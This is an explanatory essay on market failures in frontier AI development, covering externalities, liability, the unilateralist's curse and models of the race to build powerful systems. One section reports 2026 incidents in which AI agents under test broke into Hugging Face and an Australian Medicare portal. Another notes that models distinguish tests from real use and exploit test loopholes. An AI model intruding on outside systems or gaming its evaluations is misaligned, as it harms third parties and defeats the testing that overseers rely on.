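# Market failure in frontier AI development and the case for intervention

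## What is a market failure, and who says frontier AI has one?

A market failure occurs when private decisions in a market leave society worse off than it could be, because prices omit some costs, benefits or information. Economists treat it as a standard reason for government to intervene in an industry. Since at least 2019, researchers have applied the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They argue that such a company takes most of the gain from deploying a powerful system early but bears only part of the cost if the system fails, so it will tend to spend less on safety than everyone else would want. Economists developed most of the theory needed to judge that claim for older problems involving factories, farms and cars.

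### Externalities, public goods and hidden information

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and isn't included in the price. Factory smoke is the textbook example. In *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou listed what smoke costs a large town: damage to buildings and vegetables, extra washing of clothes and cleaning of rooms, and more artificial light. Neither the factory's owner nor its customers pay these costs, so the owner has no business reason to prevent the smoke, even where prevention is cheap.

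Benefits can also spill over. Pigou thought research was the most important example, because the extra reward from an invention often passes quickly from the inventor to the public as lower prices. Firms therefore do too little research. AI developers presumably create such benefits too, so finding a harm they don't pay for does not settle whether the market produces too much AI or too little.

Not every loss to an outsider is an externality. Pigou gave the example of a new process that ruins the owners of old machinery, and showed that buyers gain through lower prices what the old producers lose. By that reasoning, a developer that wins a rival's customers with a better model causes no externality, but one whose model helps a criminal empty a stranger's bank account does cause one.

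A public good is something many people can use at once without using it up, and its provider cannot easily withhold it from those who do not pay. Pigou borrowed the example of a lighthouse, which guides ships whose owners no one can conveniently charge. Each shipowner would rather let another pay, so private builders supply too few lighthouses. Published AI safety research looks much the same, because every developer can use it, including those that contributed nothing.

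Information asymmetry means that one party to a deal knows something important that the other does not. For example, the seller of a used car knows whether the brakes are worn, but the buyer cannot tell. Buyers therefore will not pay extra for good brakes, so sellers have little reason to maintain them.

### How much precaution is enough?

Efficient care is the level of precaution at which spending one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. In an invented example, a workshop's boiler might explode and do $100,000 of damage to the house next door.

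| Yearly spending on safety | Chance of explosion | Expected harm to neighbour | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $1,000 | 6% | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| $2,000 | 4% | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| $3,000 | 3.5% | $3,500 | $6,500 |

The first $1,000 spent on care prevents $4,000 of expected harm, and the second prevents $2,000. The third prevents only $500, so it isn't worth spending. Efficient care therefore costs $2,000 a year and leaves a 4% chance of an explosion. The neighbour may think that is high, but efficient care minimises the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm, which can leave some risk in place.

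Now suppose the owner has to pay for only 40% of the damage. His own expected bill is $4,000 if he spends nothing, $3,400 if he spends $1,000 and $3,600 if he spends $2,000. He therefore spends $1,000, which saves him $200 compared with spending $2,000 but raises the total cost by $1,000.

Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. The best level of spending for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. If *p* is smooth, this is where −*p′(x)h* = 1. An owner who bears only a share *s* of the harm minimises *x + s·p(x)h* instead, and stops where −*p′(x)h* = 1/*s*. If *s* is 0.4, his last dollar prevents $2.50 of expected harm, but he would have borne only $1 of it, so he spends no more. Much of the argument about frontier AI is a claim that *s* is well below 1.

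It is also partly a claim about *p*. An owner who would have to pay for all the damage, but wrongly believes that his boiler cannot explode, will spend nothing on preventing an explosion, and billing him after the accident is too late to correct that mistake.

### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

Pigou saw that the parties to a contract cannot remove an externality by rewriting the contract, since the harm falls on someone who never signed it. The state can remove it through what he called "bounties and taxes". A tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others is now called a Pigouvian tax. It makes the party who causes a cost bear it and so take it into account, which economists call internalising the cost. Pigou's own examples included British duties on petrol and motor cars, which paid for the roads that cars wore out, though he thought even these applied the principle only partially.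 For complicated cases, such as the layout of a town, he wanted an authority with direct control over building.

Forty years later, in *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) objected that economists were starting from the wrong question when they asked how to restrain the factory. He argued that harm is reciprocal, because stopping the smoke protects the neighbours but harms the factory. Economists should therefore ask which harm is worse.

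He then imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. A herd of two destroys three tons of crops a year and a herd of three destroys six, at $1 a ton, so the third animal does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he must pay $3 in compensation to keep that animal. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way the third animal costs him $3, so he keeps it only if it is worth more than that. The herd is therefore the same size under either rule, and the law affects only who ends up richer.

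Later economists named this result the Coase theorem and often read it as a case for leaving such problems to private bargaining. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, argues that Coase never meant to offer a theorem, and that he used the costless bargain, "little more than a convenient fiction," to expose the flaw in Pigou's tradition. Coase's text supports this reading. He calls the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic and lists what a real bargain requires: finding the other party, telling them you want to deal, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that everyone keeps to it. He also allows that government regulation may well do better than the market where smoke affects a vast number of people.

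People whom an AI failure might harm are in the same position as the neighbours affected by smoke, or a worse one. Suppose that a hasty release imposes an expected loss of $5 on each of ten million people, and that waiting would cost the developer $20 million. A delay would be worth $50 million to the public, so both sides could gain if the public paid the developer to wait. But if it costs $10 to find each person and get a signature, the deal would cost $100 million to arrange, which is more than the delay is worth. The delay is also a public good, like the lighthouse. It protects people whether or not they pay, so each person would prefer that others paid. Most of them don't know that they face the risk, so they wouldn't offer to pay.

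Coase did not think that failed bargaining was enough to justify government intervention. "All solutions have costs", he wrote, and his list of solutions included doing nothing. He believed that economists overrated regulation, but added that this belief was no guide to how much regulation there should be. Deciding that would require a detailed study of how each arrangement works in practice. His reciprocal point applies to AI too, since a rule that delays a dangerous system also delays any good it would have done.

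### Care, activity and the law

The boiler's owner chooses whether to run the boiler as well as how careful to be. Steven Shavell's survey of the economics of accident law, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), draws the same distinction between a motorist's decision to drive and his choice of speed. How much people drive matters because even careful drivers have more accidents if they cover twice the distance.

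The law can influence these choices in several ways. Under negligence, defendants are liable for harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care; under strict liability, they are liable either way. Ex ante regulation sets rules that apply before harm occurs, such as testing duties, standards, audits and approval. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) identifies its weak point as its dependence on what the regulator knows.

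Negligence and strict liability can both produce efficient care. If a court treats spending $2,000 a year on care as reasonable, then under negligence the boiler's owner spends $2,000 and owes nothing even if the boiler explodes. Under strict liability he also spends $2,000, because that minimizes his total cost, including the $4,000 he expects to pay in damages.

Negligence and strict liability lead the owner to different decisions about whether to run the boiler. If it earns him $5,000 a year before any of these costs, he clears $3,000 under negligence and keeps it going. Under strict liability he loses $1,000 and shuts it down, which is the right answer for society because the boiler brings in $5,000 but costs $6,000 in precaution and expected harm. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) made the general point that an injurer who escapes liability by being careful will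 expand the activity until a little more of it brings him no further benefit. He ought to stop sooner, when the benefit of a little more only equals the accident losses it causes. Shavell assumed a legal system that costs nothing to run. The boiler example also assumes that the owner can pay for the harm, which would not be true of a large enough disaster.

For a frontier developer, care would include how thoroughly it tests a model and how well it guards the model against theft and misuse. Activity would be how many systems it trains, how capable it makes them and how widely it deploys them. A developer could follow every accepted testing practice and still create more risk than its products are worth.

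### The claim about frontier AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI, a frontier developer, as their affiliation, gave an early full statement of the case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper begins with reasons a market might produce safe products without intervention. Customers who can judge safety pay more for it, accidents damage a firm's reputation, and lawsuits and new regulation are expensive. If companies and customers both had perfect information about expected harm, and markets worked well, companies would invest the right amount in safety.

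They then described how AI falls short of that. Customers cannot inspect a complex machine learning model for safety any more than they can inspect aviation software, and waiting to see whether it fails is a poor plan if a failure might be irreversible. The companies may not know how safe their systems are either, since neural networks are hard to interpret, and an overconfident company will unintentionally underinvest in safety.

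On externalities, they wrote that "harms caused by AI systems are likely to affect third parties". They compared this to a brake fault that led to the recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles in 2018 and endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. They also cited the AI software that courts use to assess defendants before trial, where bias harms the accused but the customer is the court system. They added that some harm could be too large for any company or insurer to cover, and some could fall on future generations, who cannot sue.

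Askell and colleagues hedged all this more than later users of the argument tend to. They assumed, as a kind of worst case, that companies care only about profit, though they did not find this plausible. They acknowledged that being first may bring no advantage in AI, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They called it an open question whether competition would leave developers with a collective action problem, in which each cuts back on safety although all would prefer that none did. They also warned that badly designed regulation could increase risk, and most of their proposals concern cooperation between companies. Their paper analyzes incentives and does not measure how much developers underinvest in safety.

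By 2024 the conclusion had become a premise in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which recommends that policymakers begin with broad safety principles and close oversight of how frontier developers apply them. One of the assumptions behind this advice is that "developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest". The paper acknowledges that this is an assumption and says that a different approach might be preferable if someone contests its list of assumptions.

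The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), names market failures as one of four kinds of obstacle to managing the risks of general-purpose AI. The report drew on more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The other three obstacles are gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, and the difficulty of designing and coordinating institutions, though economists usually count information asymmetry as a market failure too. The report's example of a market failure is a system that lets people create sexual images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, and "the cost to develop a product does not represent its total societal cost".

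Bengio and colleagues add that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. They also say that existing liability law may not suit harms that are hard to trace to one design choice or company. Developers know things about their training data and internal test results that outsiders do not, though Bengio and colleagues grant that companies sometimes have legitimate reasons for secrecy.

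Bengio and colleagues word their claims cautiously. They write that market dynamics "may" separate a company's incentives from what would be best for society, and that companies "may not" have enough reason to reduce harm. They do not estimate the size of this gap or recommend policies. They warn that acting on thin evidence could entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while waiting for better evidence could leave society exposed.

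## Why does the first company to deploy a powerful system not bear the full cost of failure?

The claim that there is a market failure in frontier AI is mostly about when systems are released. A developer decides when a powerful system is ready for release, and the people a failure would hurt have no say in that decision. The full argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A developer gains by releasing a powerful system before its rivals do.
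2. Releasing it earlier makes a serious failure more likely, because the developer has less time to find and fix faults.
3. If the system fails, people other than the developer bear much of the cost, and the developer never repays them.
4. A developer chooses its release date by weighing its own gains against its own costs.
5. A release is too early if it costs everyone together more than it brings them.

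A developer will therefore release a system early if its gain from doing so exceeds its own share of the expected cost, even when the total expected cost exceeds everyone's combined gain, which makes the release too early.

The first four premises are empirical, so evidence could refute them. The fifth is a standard for judging outcomes, under which a dollar lost by a stranger matters as much as a dollar earned by the developer. Anyone who thinks a company must never risk strangers' lives would want a stricter standard.

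The gain from being first has less evidence behind it than its importance to the argument would suggest. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls the advantages "plausibly enormous", citing market share, easier access to capital and perhaps geopolitical leverage, but he doesn't measure them. Askell and colleagues, as already noted, thought that being first might bring no advantage in AI.

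Extra time before release lowers the risk only if the developer can use it to find faults or improve security. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. Three more months of tests that a model can recognise might therefore reveal little.

### An early release in numbers

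Suppose a developer can release a system three months early. The head start would earn it $2 billion but add one percentage point to the chance of a failure costing $500 billion. The developer would bear $50 billion of that cost, and other people would bear the rest.

| | Gain | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | gains $1.5 billion |
| Society, if the $2 billion is new wealth | $2 billion | $5 billion | loses $3 billion |
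| Society, if the $2 billion comes from rivals | $0 | $5 billion | loses $5 billion |

The developer releases early. It would accept up to four extra percentage points of risk, because 4% of $50 billion is $2 billion. If the $2 billion is new wealth, society should accept only 0.4 points, and if the money just moves from one company to another, it should accept none. The developer would hold back if it expected to bear more than $200 billion of the $500 billion.

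The table leaves out the benefit to customers, who also get the system three months sooner. If they value the earlier access at $3 billion more than they pay for it, the early release breaks even for society in the case where the developer's gain is new wealth. A system that speeds up medical research could plausibly provide a benefit that large.

The one percentage point is a made-up figure, and the result depends heavily on it. If haste added only a tenth of a point, the expected cost to everyone would be $0.5 billion, and society would come out $1.5 billion ahead even though the developer still bore only a tenth of the harm. A gap between private and social cost therefore does not make every early release a mistake. Showing that a particular release is too early requires an estimate of the added risk, and nobody has a good one for a new kind of system.

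### Where the other $450 billion goes

The developer bears only part of the cost because the victims, like the neighbours of Pigou's factory, never had a contract with it. If a criminal uses the developer's model to help steal a hospital's records, the hospital can only sue afterwards.

Suing is worthwhile only if the loss is large enough and the victim knows whom to sue. If a failure costs 50 million people $20 each, the total is $1 billion, but hardly any of them would hire a lawyer over $20. Courts sometimes let people combine small claims, but the claimants still have to connect their losses to one company's system, and criminals who misuse a model don't usually reveal which one they used. If victims can prove the connection in one case out of four, the developer can expect to pay for at most a quarter of the harm.

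For other harms, such as death, money cannot compensate the victim, and a bad enough disaster would leave few survivors to bring claims. A disaster could also cost more than the developer owns. For scale, Friedman cites estimates of $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States and $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina. He argues that a company's liability in effect stops at what it can pay, and the victims bear the rest of the loss.

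Together, these gaps in liability could easily reduce what a developer pays for $500 billion of harm to $50 billion. Perhaps $200 billion of the harm is in losses that are each too small to sue over, and nobody can trace another $100 billion to its source. Courts might then order the developer to pay the remaining $200 billion, but a company worth $50 billion can lose only that much.

Its owners might not lose even that much. A government that depended on the company could keep it running with public money after a disaster, as several governments did with large banks in 2008. Friedman says letting a developer collapse could be unwise because it might be close to a breakthrough in safety, and because its staff and assets might pass to less scrupulous companies or foreign competitors. He was discussing when other developers should help pay its damages, but a government could find the same reasons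 persuasive. Owners who expect a rescue have less to fear from a failure. But this is a guess about how future governments would behave, and a government can save a company while wiping out its shareholders. Shareholders who expected that would have as much reason as before to want the company to be careful.

### One optimist is enough

The first developer to deploy a new kind of system has to estimate the danger from tests and judgement, because it has nothing like the millions of past accidents that a motor insurer can study.

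Where evidence is this thin, competent people will disagree about whether a system is safe enough to release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why such disagreement is dangerous when any one party can act alone. They imagined several agents who care only about the common good, each able to take a step that affects everyone. Each agent acts if it estimates the step's value to be above zero. The step happens if any estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic agent decides for all of them. Adding agents makes it more likely that at least one estimate is much too high.

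The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia is one historical example. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have done it. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the early-release example, suppose that releasing early would cost society $3 billion and that several developers could do it. Each developer's estimate of the value to society has a random error that follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $3 billion. A developer wrongly concludes that the release is beneficial if it overestimates the value by more than $3 billion, which happens about 16% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all *N* developers hold back is 0.84 to the power *N*.

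| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

In general, let *V* be the true value and *F(x)* the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. The chance that at least one of *N* agents acts is then 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. The table uses dollar amounts for a case that Bostrom and colleagues calculate in abstract units, with a true value of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1.

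None of the developers in this model is selfish, so the curse is a separate problem from the externality. Making each developer pay for all the harm it caused would not remove the curse, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to cause much harm. If five developers instead decided by majority vote and respected the result, the chance of release would fall from 58% to about 3%.

Agents can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. A sensible bidder at an auction knows that the winner is often the person who has most overestimated the prize, and bids less to allow for it. A developer could likewise ask how far to trust its own optimism, supposing that every other capable developer had considered the same step and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that, for a step equally likely to be good or bad, each of four agents does best to act only if its estimate of the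 step's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online reply to their paper, argues on similar grounds that the curse is not a flaw in collective action for every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues had already granted that sufficiently rational agents could correct for the curse, but they doubted that real people can do the calculation.

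The model probably exaggerates the effect for AI by treating developers' errors as independent. Frontier developers read much of the same research and hire from one another, so they are likely to share many errors, and a fifth developer adds less danger than the model implies. The model also assumes the step is equally good or bad whoever takes it. A developer that believes its own system is safer than a rival's would reject that assumption, and might release early for that reason.

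*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that acting alone has a better history than the theory predicts. It starts from a concession in the original paper by Bostrom and colleagues that more conformity would not clearly have improved the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most officials with access to them presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse did some good by offsetting the pressure. Neither side has counted the cases. The objection is weaker where a mistake is irreversible, since a society can't learn from a disaster it does not survive.

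The same reasoning counts against some forms of caution. If any one of several parties can block a step, the most pessimistic party decides, and too few good steps are taken. A rule that let any one of ten regulators veto new AI systems would have this fault.

### Who paid when AI agents entered outside systems in 2026?

In 2026 developers disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had entered other organisations' computer systems. These cases partly test the premise that outsiders bear the cost of failure.

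In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that it had found no impact on other customers' material, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company had to investigate the intrusion and reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents.

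Hugging Face knew who had broken in, which many victims never learn, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to develop better defences against such attacks. OpenAI had not agreed by late July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). In early August, Delangue said only that the two companies were having good talks. According to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on his CNN interview, he said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers, and that cooperation mattered more than confrontation.

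In June, an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI said that it learned of the intrusion only in August and that its own review had found no access to patient records (Computertrends, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). The Australian government carried out its own review, presumably at taxpayers' expense. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian Parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). It is unclear whether OpenAI has offered Australia any money.

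Delangue pointed out that OpenAI was not alone, since Anthropic, another frontier developer, had reported the results of an internal check prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. It is also unclear whether Anthropic compensated the outside organisations involved.

OpenAI has borne some of the cost. It was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other incidents and had notified over 100 organisations, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. At that rate, a full year of searching would cost more than $180 million. The spending helps outsiders find out what happened to them but does not reimburse them. OpenAI's share of the total cost is unknown because there is no total for what the affected organisations spent on their own investigations.

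These incidents are the clearest evidence for the point about tracing harm, because victims can't seek compensation for an intrusion they don't know about. Developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told state investigators of more than 80. International Business Times UK notes that this doesn't mean 80 attacks succeeded. Australia plans to make reporting compulsory, but Computertrends describes disclosure as still at companies' discretion.

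Two lawsuits try to make developers bear some of the cost. In one, filed in California in September, the public-interest law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accused OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants an injunction. OpenAI said the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

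California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He seeks an injunction, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending on its review each day. A court could count many more violations, and the surrendered profits could be far larger. Even so, these remedies are not designed to reimburse an organisation like Hugging Face for its cleanup costs.

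The incidents are weaker evidence that haste causes failures. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test, so a premature product launch did not cause it, although developers can rush testing too. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but no court has ruled on that claim. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If every lab does have the problem, the cause could be competitive pressure they all face, or these agents could be hard to control however much a company spends.

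All these losses were much smaller than the ones the argument concerns. The $100 million Delangue requested is one five-thousandth of the $500 billion failure in the example. OpenAI could presumably pay $100 million if a court or settlement required it, but a $500 billion bill could exceed everything a developer owns. In that case, even a victim who won in court would go mostly unpaid.

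## How does the race to be first add to the problem?

In the early-release example, the developer's $2 billion was either new wealth or money taken from rivals. If it comes from rivals, they have a reason to hurry too, and each company's haste pushes the others to go faster. Two forces drive this race. One is the hazard externality, the part of the added risk of catastrophe that falls on others and that a developer ignores when deciding how fast to move. The other is the contest for the prize, in which a developer that arrives earlier gains commercial leadership at its rivals' expense without increasing the total to be won. A developer that bore all the risk it created would still want to beat its rivals, so removing the externality would not end the race.

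### The winner takes everything

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI system. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, and it gets the prize only if it avoids one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates and extends the model, describes the result as a race to the bottom, in which each team can improve its odds of winning by cutting safety, and that encourages the others to cut theirs.

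Suppose the teams know each other's capability and a loser gets nothing. The runner-up would give up all its safety rather than lose, so the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If the runner-up valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, it would give up less safety to win, and the same leader could choose 0.6.

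More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. If losers get nothing, the risk of disaster is therefore 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the risk of disaster. Suppose none of the teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team's payoff is then its chance of winning times its chance of avoiding disaster. A small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by as much as it lowers the chance of avoiding disaster, so the team stops cutting when the two chances are equal. With two teams, both chances are then 50%, so the risk of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. With five teams, both are 20%, so the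 risk is 80% instead of 83%.

The teams in this model each choose once, at the same time, so they can't respond to each other. The model also leaves out how long development takes, so it can't show how much a race speeds teams up.

### What is one more month worth?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race over a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* developers chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research, which makes models stronger. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out what all of them stood to gain.

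If no catastrophe happens, each developer ends up with a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. A developer's payoff is

*U* = *e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*)

The first factor is the probability that the industry gets through without a catastrophe, where *H* is the danger accumulated over the period, averaged across developers. The second reduces the payoff at a rate *r* per month over the *T* months the developer takes to arrive. The third is what the developer expects to own at the end, where *p* is its chance of the prize. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by *e*^κ, so κ measures how much the prize depends on being early.

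Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers *H*. Delay helps because safety researchers keep learning. In Gan's numbers, a year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also means the world spends longer with systems that may already be unsafe. If safety researchers learned nothing, *V* would be negative and delay would only add to the danger.

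A developer racing against two equal rivals for a prize worth three times *B* has a one in three chance of winning, so it expects to end up with 2*B*. With Gan's value for κ, a head start of one month raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. That is worth 0.05*B*, or 2.5% of what it expects to own. Arriving a month sooner adds another 0.25%, because money is worth more now than later, for a total of 2.75%.

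Against this the developer sets the added danger, but it counts only a third of it, since the other two thirds fall on its rivals. It therefore refuses to wait a month unless waiting lowers *H* by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In general, if π is the prize's share of everything the industry will own at the end, a racing developer stops speeding up where

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan compares this with a common rule, which sets one research share for every developer and picks the share that gives them the largest total payoff. Some developer wins the prize whatever the shared speed, so the prize drops out of the calculation. The rule also counts all the danger to the industry. It therefore stops where

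*V* = *r*

which is 0.25% a month. The racing developers demand 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

In Gan's calibration, three racing developers use half their computing power for capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the probability is 6%.

The common rule achieves this by cutting capability research to 0.06% of computing power. That is close to a shutdown at first, but Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever developers do with it. After 69 months it would have grown almost 3,000-fold, and 0.06% of it would be more than a developer's entire stock at the start. The same growth limits the effect of moderate restraint, so halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months. If the rule could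 delay arrival by no more than a year, the probability of catastrophe would be at least 47%.

### Separating the two forces

Gan removed each force in turn to see how much of the gap it explains.

| | Required fall in *H* per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
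| Racing, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

How much the contest contributes depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 points, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the hazard externality is removed first, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders.

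The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private reason to hurry. The contest raises the required fall in *H* by 2.5% a month when each developer counts all the danger it adds, and by 7.5% when each counts only a third. Part of the contest's effect therefore depends on the externality, so there is no single correct way to divide the total effect between them.

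The split also depends on how dangerous full speed is. Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule lowers to 3.8%. In this case the contest explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the externality is the larger force on average.

### Measures that leave the race running

If one developer slows to the coordinated pace and its two rivals are free to respond, they slow too, but only cut research from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement from binding all three. But if the prize were smaller than Gan assumes, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

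Requiring more safety research reduces risk less when developers respond by doing more capability research. When developers must each spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they raise capability research from 50% to 75%, so the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, it is about 4%. Developers would also offset part of the gain from better safety research. If researchers learned 25% faster, the probability would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but developers would speed up and it would end at 66%.

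Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not slow the race in the model because each company can still choose its speed, but it could lower the danger by improving safety work. Gan did not model how well the audits would work.

In the model, having every developer publish its capability findings immediately would slow them all to the coordinated pace without limiting anyone's speed. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also bring everyone's arrival forward and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each would then face the same trade-off as the industry as a whole, and would stop where a coordinated industry would, at *V* = *r*.

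Gan points out that real releases come after a delay, that developers keep some research private, and that foreign rivals read what they publish. Another problem with using this result to defend open release is that the model covers only catastrophes caused by AI that escapes its developers' control. It leaves out criminals who download a powerful system and misuse it.

### How much weight can Gan's numbers bear?

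Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them a scenario. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose κ to match. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race that fast, but it isn't evidence that they are racing.

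The results depend heavily on how decisive the contest is. If it were half as decisive, racing developers would put 8% of their computing power into capability research and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were twice as decisive, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability would be 81%. The other 5% would go to safety, leaving nothing to serve customers. Developers can do this in the model because they earn no income from customers during the race. Real companies have bills to pay, so Gan probably overstates how far competition can push them.

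The contest cannot explain why developers would settle on 50%, whatever the value of κ, if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. In the low-probability case, impatience and the hazard externality alone would push them past 50%. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 5% to 10%, which is below the 11.8% threshold. Gan answers that the model assumes a full-speed takeoff, so its probability ought to be higher than a general estimate that includes slower futures. That seems fair, but it leaves a lot of room for disagreement about which case applies.

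The common rule is also not the best outcome for society, because it maximises only the developers' combined payoff. It leaves out the people a catastrophe would harm, whose interests would favour going slower still, and the customers who would wait longer for better systems, whose interests would favour going faster. The externality in this model is only the harm developers do to one another, so the harm to outsiders described in the previous section is additional.

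A common rule that bound one country's developers but not their foreign competitors might leave them in the position of Gan's single restrained company. Bengio and colleagues report that governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important, and that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures if it thinks others will not.

### Rivals that can react

In Gan's model, developers choose a speed at the start and never change it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment, and it reaches a more hopeful conclusion about voluntary restraint.

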